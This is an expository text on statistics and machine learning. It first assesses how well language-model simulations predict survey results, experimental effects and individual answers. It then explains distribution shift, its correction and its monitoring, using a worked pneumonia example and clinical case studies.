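A treatment effect is the change that a treatment causes in the average answer. For example, if a random half of the people read that the charge will pay for new buses, the effect is their average answer minus the other half's. If a simulator's averages are too high by the same amount in both halves, it still gets the effect right. It can also get the average across everyone right but the effect wrong, if it is too high in one half and too low by the same amount in the other.

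### Group averages and missing variety

In 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested simulated polls by having a language model retake three recent surveys once for each of several thousand real respondents (*Methodology*, 2026). Each prompt contained that person's demographic details and 71 answers from an earlier political survey.

Chapekis, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that simulated survey results missed the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. A random poll of ten people would have about the same average error on a question that splits the public evenly. The average answers of Peng and colleagues' digital twins were off by 0.35 standard deviations, which is also roughly the error of a sample of ten.

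Pew chose to simulate individuals even though earlier research had found that asking a model directly for a group's average is generally more accurate. Simulated polls may also do better on familiar questions. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that simulated polls missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points in 14 Senate races in 2026, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result.

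Accuracy also depends on the model. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compares two models' simulations of the same 6,700 people. In the real survey, 69% were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. The simulated share was 70% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 100% with GPT-5.1. On whether the country's big problems have clear solutions, GPT-5.1's result matched the survey almost exactly, while Claude's was about 30 percentage points off.

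A result like 100% may come from treating a best guess as a realistic answer. If 70% of every kind of person are dissatisfied, "dissatisfied" is the best guess for each of them, so a poll made up of best guesses will show 100% dissatisfied. Rarer answers then disappear. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 47% of the questions had at least one option that no simulated respondent chose, which never happened in the human surveys.

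Peng and colleagues found that simulated answers varied too little in 154 of their 164 outcomes. More variety would not necessarily make the individual forecasts more accurate. If forecasts correlate at 0.20 with the real answers, their squared error is lowest when they vary only a fifth as much as the answers do. The best forecasts for individuals therefore produce an unrealistically uniform population, so a developer has to decide whether the simulator should predict individuals or represent a population.

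Errors also differ between groups. Pew's simulated answers missed by 16.1 points for Republicans and 13.6 for Democrats, and by 15.1 for Black adults and 12.5 for White adults. Part of the error for Republicans arose because their opinions had changed. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) shows that President Trump's real approval fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, mainly because of a decline among Republicans. The simulated figure was 46% both times, close to his real approval at the start of his term.

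### Treatment effects

Language models have done better at predicting which treatments work. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to each version of the material, and used the difference between versions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85.

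A correlation shows whether the order and relative spacing of the predicted effects are right, but not whether their size is right. If three messages raise support by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points and a simulator predicts 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect although every prediction is five times too large. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, found the same in five experiments. In the 2026 revision of their study, simulations based on demographics overestimated effects by a median factor of 8.2, and simulations based on interviews and survey answers by 4.9. Some of the overestimate arises because simulated answers vary too little. The team measured effects in standard deviations, so a smaller spread of answers makes the same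 change look larger. A researcher who planned an experiment from such a simulation would recruit far too few people, because the number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect. An effect overstated 4.9 times leads to a sample about 24 times too small.

The main objection to these successes is that the model's training data may have included the results. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai raised this objection in *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2023) and argued that the training data should contain nothing from the experiment being tested. Ashokkumar and colleagues reply that their correlations remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff.

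This answers the objection that GPT-4 merely repeated known results, but a model can also rely on the literature less directly. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. Their digital twins showed it strongly in a classic experiment and not at all in a newly designed one. Many new survey experiments test familiar ideas, so a model that predicts textbook effects could do well on them and still fail when the idea itself is new.

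Performance also falls as the experiments become harder. In 15 very large studies that tested many treatments at once, Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations, though experts' pooled predictions did no better. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments in real-world settings, with weaker results on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which show whether a treatment's effect depends on another factor, such as who receives it.

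### One person's answers

Peng and colleagues ran the broadest test of digital twins. Their participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences, which took nearly two and a half hours on average. The researchers gave these answers to GPT-4.1 and then put 19 new studies to 1,784 of the participants and their twins. Random answers had an accuracy of 0.629, and the simulations did as follows:

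| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The hundreds of extra answers barely improved accuracy. They helped more with ranking people, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.20. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall, and neither did Centaur, a model made for predicting human behaviour.

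Park and colleagues had more success. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also took the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to 150 GSS questions without being given the participant's answer to the question it was predicting.

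| Forecast | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations based on a demographic description are barely more accurate than predicting the most common answer for everyone, but the interviews and survey answers clearly improve accuracy. The fine-tuned model had an advantage over the simulations because it learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers founded a company that develops such simulations.

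The two studies probably got such different results because Park and colleagues' background information matched their questions more closely. They removed 27 GSS questions that duplicated interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, such as whether a person would share a particular article. When Park and colleagues moved from attitudes to games with real money, the extra information stopped helping in their study too. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fullest simulation's predictions were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make each game's average choice.

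Peng and colleagues also tested how well the 500 answers could predict new ones. They trained decision trees on up to 650 participants' real answers to each new question, using the same background information to make the predictions. The correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of the twins' weakness therefore comes from the limits of that information, which a better language model would not remove.

Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people who were better educated, richer or politically moderate. More information about a person can make accuracy more even across groups. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap between the best and worst predicted ideological groups was 7.9 points with demographics alone and 5.2 with interviews and surveys. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. The participants' own consistency over two weeks also differed by 5.2 points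 between ideological groups, so some people may be harder to predict.

Predictions that correlate only weakly with people's answers still have some use if real people remain in the study. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* examines experiments in which a model's predictions supplement human answers. If the predictions have correlation $r$ with those answers, a standard statistical adjustment lowers the variance of the estimated effect by a fraction $r^2$. A correlation of 0.20 reduces the number of participants needed by only 4%, while a correlation of 0.6 would reduce it by 36%.

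### What people's own consistency implies

No simulator can be right every time about people who change their answers within two weeks, so researchers often divide a simulator's accuracy by the participants' own consistency. The 85% that Peng and colleagues cite from the first version of Park and colleagues' study is such a ratio, not the share of correct answers. With the revised numbers, the fullest simulation reaches 72.8/79.5, or 92%, but predicting the most common answer for everyone already reaches 75%.

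Scores above 79.5% are also attainable. Suppose a man says "yes" to a question 88% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of his answers agree with probability $0.88^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 0.79$. A forecaster who knows this and always predicts "yes" is right 88% of the time, and so predicts him better than his own earlier answer does.

Suppose a person gives answer $k$ with probability $p_k$, and $p_1$ is the probability of their most likely answer. The best forecast is right with probability $p_1$, and two independent answers agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, which lies between $p_1^2$ and $p_1$. An average agreement of 79.5% therefore means that the best possible average accuracy is between 79.5% and $\sqrt{0.795}$, or about 89%. It would be 79.5% if some people always gave the same answer and the others answered at random. The calculation assumes that these probabilities stay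 the same for two weeks.

Correlations have a similar limit. If answers consist of a stable tendency plus independent noise, the highest possible correlation with a single answer is the square root of the test-retest correlation. On GSS questions with ordered answers, participants' two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.76, which gives a limit of 0.87. The fullest simulation reached 0.64. For participants' inconsistency alone to explain a correlation of 0.20, the retest correlation would have to be as low as 0.04.

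### Centaur and the question of mechanism

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used the third method, fine-tuning, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 participants, and trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on that text. The new model, Centaur, predicts each choice from the instructions and everything the participant has done so far in the session.

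Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average logarithmic score was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice the participant made, while Llama assigned 56% and the specialised models 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

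Predicting these choices differs from predicting a stranger's opinions because Centaur receives the participant's earlier choices. Someone who has pressed the left button eight times in a row will probably press it again. The specialised models used one set of parameters for all participants, so part of Centaur's lead over them may come from picking up individual habits.

Liu and Ding (2025) argue in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that Centaur does not really understand the instructions. According to an abstract of their work, they changed the instructions to test whether the model relied on the task or on superficial statistical cues. They conclude that it had learned shortcuts, which Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes as overfitting.

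The original study contains some evidence against simple overfitting. Centaur was trained on a game about spaceships searching for treasure, and it also predicted choices in a version about magic carpets (0.51, against 0.61 for a specialised model). It did well in a game with three options after training on similar games with two options or more than three, and it beat Llama on logic problems, a type of task missing from its training data. Memorised answers can't explain these results, but a shortcut such as "people repeat a choice that was just rewarded" could explain some of them, because it would work in many games.

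A second objection is that a good fit does not reveal how people think. In the spaceship game, some players repeat choices that were rewarded, while others work out which ship usually flies to which planet. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play whole games by itself, it produced both patterns, as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that Centaur can produce the same behavior without the mechanism that the theory describes. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes a related criticism, though it praises the collection of experiments as a resource.

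Binz and colleagues say the next step is to develop a theory, and they show how Centaur might help find one. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts. Another language model proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert's rating to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people had followed the better expert against the majority. A new rule that weighed both the majority's ratings and the better expert's rating scored 71.7. It fit the choices as well as Centaur did, using a formula that a psychologist can read.

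## Distribution shift: when new cases differ from the training data

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on altered games because a model can predict familiar cases well and still fail on unfamiliar ones. The guarantees behind test scores and conformal ranges do not cover such failures. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases people later use it on. Some kinds of shift can be corrected exactly, but others require collecting new outcomes.

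### Three kinds of shift

Suppose an emergency department has a model that predicts pneumonia from one feature, whether a nurse hears crackles in the patient's lungs. The model learned from 1,000 patients, of whom 100 had pneumonia. Nurses heard crackles in 90 of these 100 and in 90 of the other 900. Half of the 180 patients with crackles had pneumonia, so the model gives such patients a 50% chance. It gives everyone else a 1.2% chance, because 10 of the 820 patients without crackles had pneumonia.

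The joint distribution of the features $X$ and the outcome $Y$ factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

The usual names for shifts refer to these factors:

- Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. For example, the hospital opens a lung clinic, and doctors refer so many people with crackles that they make up half of its patients. Crackles still mean a 50% chance of pneumonia.
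- Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$, the base rate, while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. In summer only 2% of patients have pneumonia, but nurses still hear crackles in 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't.
- Concept shift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. Suppose inexperienced nurses take over. They hear crackles in only 36 of 100 patients with pneumonia and in 144 of 900 without it.

The table below shows the numbers per 1,000 patients. The last column is the error rate of a rule that predicts pneumonia whenever the nurse hears crackles.

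| Setting | With crackles | Of these, pneumonia | Without crackles | Of these, pneumonia | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 180 | 90 (50%) | 820 | 10 (1.2%) | 10.0% |
| Lung clinic (covariate shift) | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 6 (1.2%) | 25.6% |
| Summer (label shift) | 116 | 18 (15.5%) | 884 | 2 (0.2%) | 10.0% |
| New nurses (concept shift) | 180 | 36 (20%) | 820 | 64 (7.8%) | 20.8% |

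In the lung clinic, every forecast is still correct, and the error rate rises only because more patients are hard cases. The error rate doesn't change in summer, even though the true probability is now 15.5% when the model forecasts 50%.

The definitions overlap. Label shift usually changes $P(Y\mid X)$ too, as the summer row shows, so "concept shift" here means a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ that a new base rate cannot explain. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that label shift can also count as covariate shift when the features fully determine the outcome, unless the definitions exclude this case. Real shifts can combine several changes, as *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) stresses.

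### Importance weighting for covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the old records contain everything needed to work out how the model will do in the new setting. They just contain it in the wrong proportions. Let $L(x,y)$ be the loss on a case with features $x$ and outcome $y$. The expected loss on new cases is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[L] &= \sum_x P_{\text{new}}(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,L(x,y)\\
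&= \sum_x P_{\text{old}}(x)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,L(x,y)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[w(X)\,L\big], \qquad w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line assumes that $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in both settings. For the lung clinic, each patient with crackles in the old data gets a weight of 500/180, or 2.78, and each patient without crackles gets 500/820, or 0.61. The rule made 90 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second, so its error rate at the clinic is $90 \times 2.78 + 10 \times 0.61$, or 256 per 1,000. This calculation doesn't require diagnosing any clinic patients.

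When there are many features, analysts can't count the patients with each combination of them. They can train a classifier to tell old records from new ones and turn its output into weights. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a record a probability $\pi$ of being new, the record's weight is $\pi/(1-\pi)$. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used such a classifier to compare states and cities.

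Fitting a model with the same weights helps mainly when the model is too simple to match $P(Y\mid X)$ everywhere. The weights then make it fit best where the new cases are.

Weighting fails if the new setting has cases with no counterpart in the old one. If the emergency department never saw children and the clinic does, then $P_{\text{old}}(x)$ is zero for children and no weight exists. Values beyond the training range, such as a record temperature, cause the same problem. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that without overlap the usual measure of concept shift isn't well defined, since there is no old relationship to compare with the new one.

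Thin overlap is nearly as bad. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 old patients were children, but half of the clinic's patients are children. Each child's record then gets a weight of 50 and each adult's a weight of 0.505. By a common formula, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the weighted records are only as informative as about 40 equally weighted ones, because ten children carry half the total weight.

### Correcting for a new base rate

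Label shift also has an exact correction, and it is easiest in odds. A 50% forecast means odds of 1 to 1. The model learned at a base rate of 10%, which means odds of 1 to 9, so crackles must have multiplied the odds by 9. In summer the base rate is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying by the same 9 gives 9 to 49, which is a probability of $9/58$, or 15.5%, as in the table. In general, if $\pi$ is the old base rate and $\pi'$ the new one,

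$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Every forecast moves by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so the order of the patients stays the same. Temperature scaling can't make this adjustment, because it leaves a 50% forecast at 50%.

If the hospital doesn't know the summer base rate, it can infer it from the share of patients with crackles. If a share $\pi'$ of patients have pneumonia, nurses will hear crackles in $0.9\pi' + 0.1(1-\pi')$ of all patients. They hear them in 11.6%, so $\pi'$ is 2%. Again, the hospital needs no diagnoses, as long as the shift really is a label shift.

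### Why no reweighting repairs concept shift

When the new nurses take over, the chance of pneumonia among patients with crackles falls from 50% to 20%. Weighting the old patients by their features changes how much those with crackles count, but half of them still had pneumonia. Weighting by outcome multiplies the odds of pneumonia by the same factor in patients with and without crackles. Under the new nurses, the odds fall to a quarter with crackles and rise almost sevenfold without, so no single factor fits both groups. Combining the two kinds of weight doesn't help, because the feature weights cancel out of the odds within each group.

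Only weights for each combination of crackles and pneumonia would work, and calculating them requires outcomes for the new cases. An analyst who has those outcomes can refit the model instead.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Suppose the hospital sees that the share of patients with crackles has dropped to 11.6% and has no confirmed diagnoses yet. The drop could be a label shift or a covariate shift, and the features would be the same in both cases. If it is a label shift, 20 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia and the rule's error rate is 10%. If it is a covariate shift, 69 have pneumonia and the error rate is 6.9%.

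Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that this problem is general. Even someone who has complete knowledge of the old distribution and of the new features can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary model only if some further assumption pins down the new $P(Y\mid X)$. The reasoning is short:

1. Suppose two versions of the new $P(Y\mid X)$ both fit everything the analyst has.
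2. Take a rule that answers "yes" wherever the first version gives the higher probability and "no" wherever the second does.
3. This rule makes fewer errors if the first version is true than if the second is.
4. The analyst sees the same data in both cases, so any method will give the same estimate in both, and at least one of the estimates is wrong.

At one extreme, everyone with crackles has pneumonia and nobody else does, so the rule's error rate is 0%. At the other, everyone has pneumonia except the people with crackles, and the error rate is 100%. The records without diagnoses look identical in both cases.

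Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data can still be useful despite the theorem, and Garg and colleagues propose a method for doing it. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of old cases. They find the confidence level that 90% of old cases exceed, then estimate the classifier's accuracy in a new setting as the share of new cases above that level. Across a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method works when confidence falls in step with accuracy, and Garg and colleagues say that it must fail for some shifts.

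### Accuracy on the line and its exceptions

If real shifts are milder than the worst case, a model's accuracy on old data might still help predict its accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on data from another source. On a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%, the points often fell very close to a straight line. For one standard collection of small photographs and a later reproduction of it, the line fitted 1,060 models with an $R^2$ of 0.997. The models were less accurate on the new photographs but ranked in nearly the same order.

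Finding the line normally takes some labelled new cases. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a method for neural networks that needs no new labels. When the networks' accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree lie on the same line, and agreement can be measured without labels. When the accuracies were only loosely related, the agreement rates were too, which gives the analyst some warning. But the impossibility argument still applies. If someone reversed every new outcome without changing the features, the networks would agree exactly as often as before, and the estimate would stay the same.

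Miller and colleagues reported exceptions from the start. In tumour detection from tissue images, models that were 95% accurate at the original hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate at a new one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy labels together with irrelevant features can make the relationship between accuracy on old and new data negative, so that choosing the model that did best on old data gives worse results on new data.

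An average can also hide such reversals. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on chest X-rays from a hospital system that the models had not trained on. Across all 71,433 images, the models' accuracy on old and new data had a correlation of 0.86. For a subset of 55,000 it was −0.60. The team had searched for a subset with a negative correlation, which makes the result less surprising. However, the reversal also appeared in models not used in the search, and random subsets didn't show it. In a benchmark of drawings and photographs, the largest such subset was only 6% of the images.

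*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further, arguing that the line is an artefact of the benchmarks, most of which lack shifts where relying on a misleading shortcut would lower a model's accuracy. Results on tabular data fit this reading. Liu and colleagues found that a line fitted fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.84) when they created an artificial covariate shift by changing the mix of ages. The $R^2$ was only 0.19 for income models moved from California to Puerto Rico, and 0.04 for traffic accident models moved from California to Oregon.

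### Which shifts occur in practice

Liu and colleagues also measured how much of each loss came from changes in the features and how much from changes in $P(Y\mid X)$. They examined 169 pairs of places or times, mostly from US census data, in which accuracy dropped by more than 8 percentage points. Changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ accounted for more than half of the drop in 87% of the pairs (80% according to the paper's introduction).

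One explanation for concept shift in tables is that they leave out relevant variables. The California income model lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, but adding a feature for how well people speak English reduced the loss to 2.1 points. Concept shift is rarer with photographs because a photograph usually contains whatever a person needs to label it. This suggests that concept shift comes more from missing variables than from changes in how the world works, which is encouraging because researchers can sometimes collect those variables.

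The 87% covers only large drops, nearly all of them between places, so it shouldn't be read as a general rate. When Liu and colleagues applied a model of public health insurance trained on 2010 data to 2017 data, changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ accounted for 13% of the drop. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) cautions that its measures of the three shifts, which come from finite samples, cannot prove which one caused a drop. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared a network pretrained for tables with an established tree-based method on nine datasets, and both were less accurate under concept shift than under covariate shift.

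Shifts are milder in clinical studies that follow one population over time, where the overall level of risk changes more than the pattern of risk. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, examined a score for the chance that a US veteran will die or enter hospital within 90 days. Between 2017 and 2021, the share of veterans with either outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0% overall, and from 18.3% to 14.3% among the tenth with the highest scores.

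Most of that second drop follows from the first. At the start, the top tenth included 48% of the veterans who had an outcome and 8.5% of the rest. At a base rate of 3.0%, those same rates would have lowered the 18.3% to about 15%. The features had also shifted, especially those for visits and laboratory tests, but Kolla and colleagues did not reduce the drift by retraining the model without the shifted features.

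Two other studies found the same stability in ranking. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* used a Polish intensive care registry covering 2010 to 2020. Of 37 adjusted associations between features and death, 15 changed significantly, but the changes partly cancelled out, and the fitted model mainly needed a new baseline risk. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* applied a score fitted in 2015 to later American surveys. By 2023, the changes in features alone would have raised the average risk by 1.9 points, but the actual rate rose by 0.9, so a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ must have offset about one point of the increase.

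### Calibration usually fails before ranking does

Clinical studies measure ranking by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the AUROC compares the two groups, it does not depend on their sizes, and a pure label shift leaves it unchanged. A label shift can still make calibration worse. In the summer example, the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.049 while accuracy stays at 90%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives an example in which a label shift raises ECE from 0.01 to 0.15 while accuracy drops only modestly.

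Real models can also lose calibration on new data while their AUROC rises. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (July 2026), Williams, Sinha and colleagues tested a model that predicts at triage whether an emergency patient will need a bed. They fitted it to 2016 and 2017 data from an Australian hospital and ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC rose from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.012 to 0.047. Someone checking only the AUROC would have missed the loss of calibration. The model's forecast of how many beds the hospital would need was off by 7.4 a day.

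The thyroid cancer model in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* had an AUROC close to 0.90 on patients from elsewhere, but the number of events that occurred was only 61% of the number it had predicted.

A model's ranking of cases can also get worse. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* reports that AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.586 in the first year after training. The share of resistant infections halved that year, but a change in base rate alone can't lower AUROC. Either something else changed too, or the first figure was too high. The later test had only 60 patients, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

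### Two famous failures

Google Flu Trends is a classic example of a model whose learned relationship changed after training. From 2008, Google estimated current flu levels from how often people searched for certain terms, a week or two before official reports. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) reviews its record. Google's developers had searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 official data points, which raised the risk of overfitting. The system missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. The paper also blames changes to Google's search service, which altered what people typed even when flu levels had not changed.

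Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, but researchers kept using search data. ARGO, a system published that year, combined searches with recent official figures and was refitted every week.

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using a sepsis model sold by Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan in 2021. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team found 0.63, and the model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. In other outside tests, the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

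Distribution shift was only part of the problem. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as a feature, so it could score well by picking out patients whose doctors already suspected an infection.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. In February 2026, Wong, Currey and colleagues, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published a test on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems:

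| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lowest and highest of the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The 2021 findings therefore no longer describe the current product, although more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. All four health systems had tuned the model locally, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from tuning. Even after tuning, one system had to set its alarm at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while another had to set it at 37. The alerts also remain a burden, with 21 to 35 for each case of sepsis in the following 12 hours.

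### What monitoring can detect

The cheapest monitoring watches the features, because they arrive at once and outcomes may take months. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). If a share $b_i$ of the training cases and a share $a_i$ of the new ones fall in bin $i$,

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i-b_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}.$$

Analysts usually treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift. In the pneumonia example, these thresholds are almost exactly backwards. The lung clinic has a PSI of 0.49, although every forecast there is correct. The PSI is only 0.03 in summer, when the 50% forecasts are more than three times too high, and zero for the new nurses.

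Feature drift is still a useful hint in practice. *Beyond reweighting* compared pairs of randomised experiments at different sites and found that the size of the covariate shift helps to predict the size of the shift in $P(Y\mid X)$, which can't be measured without outcomes. A high PSI is therefore a good reason to collect some outcomes before deciding whether to retrain the model or switch it off.

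Once outcomes arrive, a single summary metric isn't enough to check a model's performance. In a study of blood glucose forecasts, *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, adding 20 mg/dL to every sensor reading left the AUROC about the same but clearly lowered the share of events the model caught. Averages over all patients can also hide large drops in performance for some groups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a search for the groups with the largest drops. For a health insurance model moved between US states, the search identified people who were unemployed or whose parents were outside the labour force.

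### Recalibration, retraining and the number of new cases

If only the overall level of risk has changed, the hospital needs to estimate just one number to correct the model. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of heart complications in Kawasaki disease, made this correction when the complication affected 9.7% of patients in one city and 2.4% in another.

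The precision of the hospital's base-rate estimate depends more on the number of pneumonia cases than on the number of patients. Among 1,000 summer patients with confirmed diagnoses, the hospital expects 20 cases of pneumonia, give or take about 4.5. Its estimate of the base rate will typically fall between 1.6% and 2.4%, and the corrected forecast for a patient with crackles between 13% and 18%, which is rough but far better than 50%. To estimate the base rate to within a tenth of its value, the hospital would need about 100 cases, which would take about 5,000 patients.

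Correcting for concept shift takes more data, because every relationship may have changed. Under an old rule of thumb of ten events per coefficient, refitting a model with 50 features at a base rate of 2% requires 25,000 patients. It helps to know which cases to collect. Liu and colleagues looked for the people in Puerto Rico whose incomes the California model predicted worst. These were largely women over 30 with a degree and a full-time job in fields such as management, law or education. The team then added 250 Puerto Rican cases to the training data, either at random or from this group, and recommends collecting data from such groups as an effective remedy.

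Recalibrating a model on old data does not reliably keep it calibrated when new cases differ. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperature scaling to clear satellite images and then tested the classifier on heavily clouded ones. The expected calibration error was 0.400 without the correction and 0.403 with it. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe distortions, image classifiers recalibrated on clean data did worse than those that had not been recalibrated.

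Regular retraining restored some of the Australian triage model's lost performance. Retraining every three or six months lowered its average ECE from 0.047 to between 0.026 and 0.028, and its daily bed error from 7.4 to between 4.0 and 4.5. Retraining every six months worked as well as every three. Neither schedule brought the ECE back to 0.012, and bed errors continued to grow over the years. Williams and colleagues suggest this is because each new fit used all past records, which gave little weight to recent changes such as those during the pandemic. Dropping old records would let the model adapt faster but leave it with fewer events to learn from.

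### Adaptive conformal ranges

Conformal prediction, which turns forecasts into ranges with a chosen coverage, also depends on new cases being exchangeable with old ones. Gibbs and Candès found a way to do without that assumption in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method watches its own misses. Let $\alpha$ be the miss rate that the user wants and $\alpha_t$ the miss rate for which the recipe is set at step $t$. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the outcome falls outside the range and 0 otherwise. After each outcome,

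$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With a target of 90% coverage and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.02, each miss lowers the setting by 0.018, which widens the next range, and each hit raises the setting by 0.002. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the setting holds steady only when coverage is 90%.

The long-run guarantee follows by adding up the updates over $T$ steps:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right| = \frac{|\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1|}{\gamma T} \le \frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

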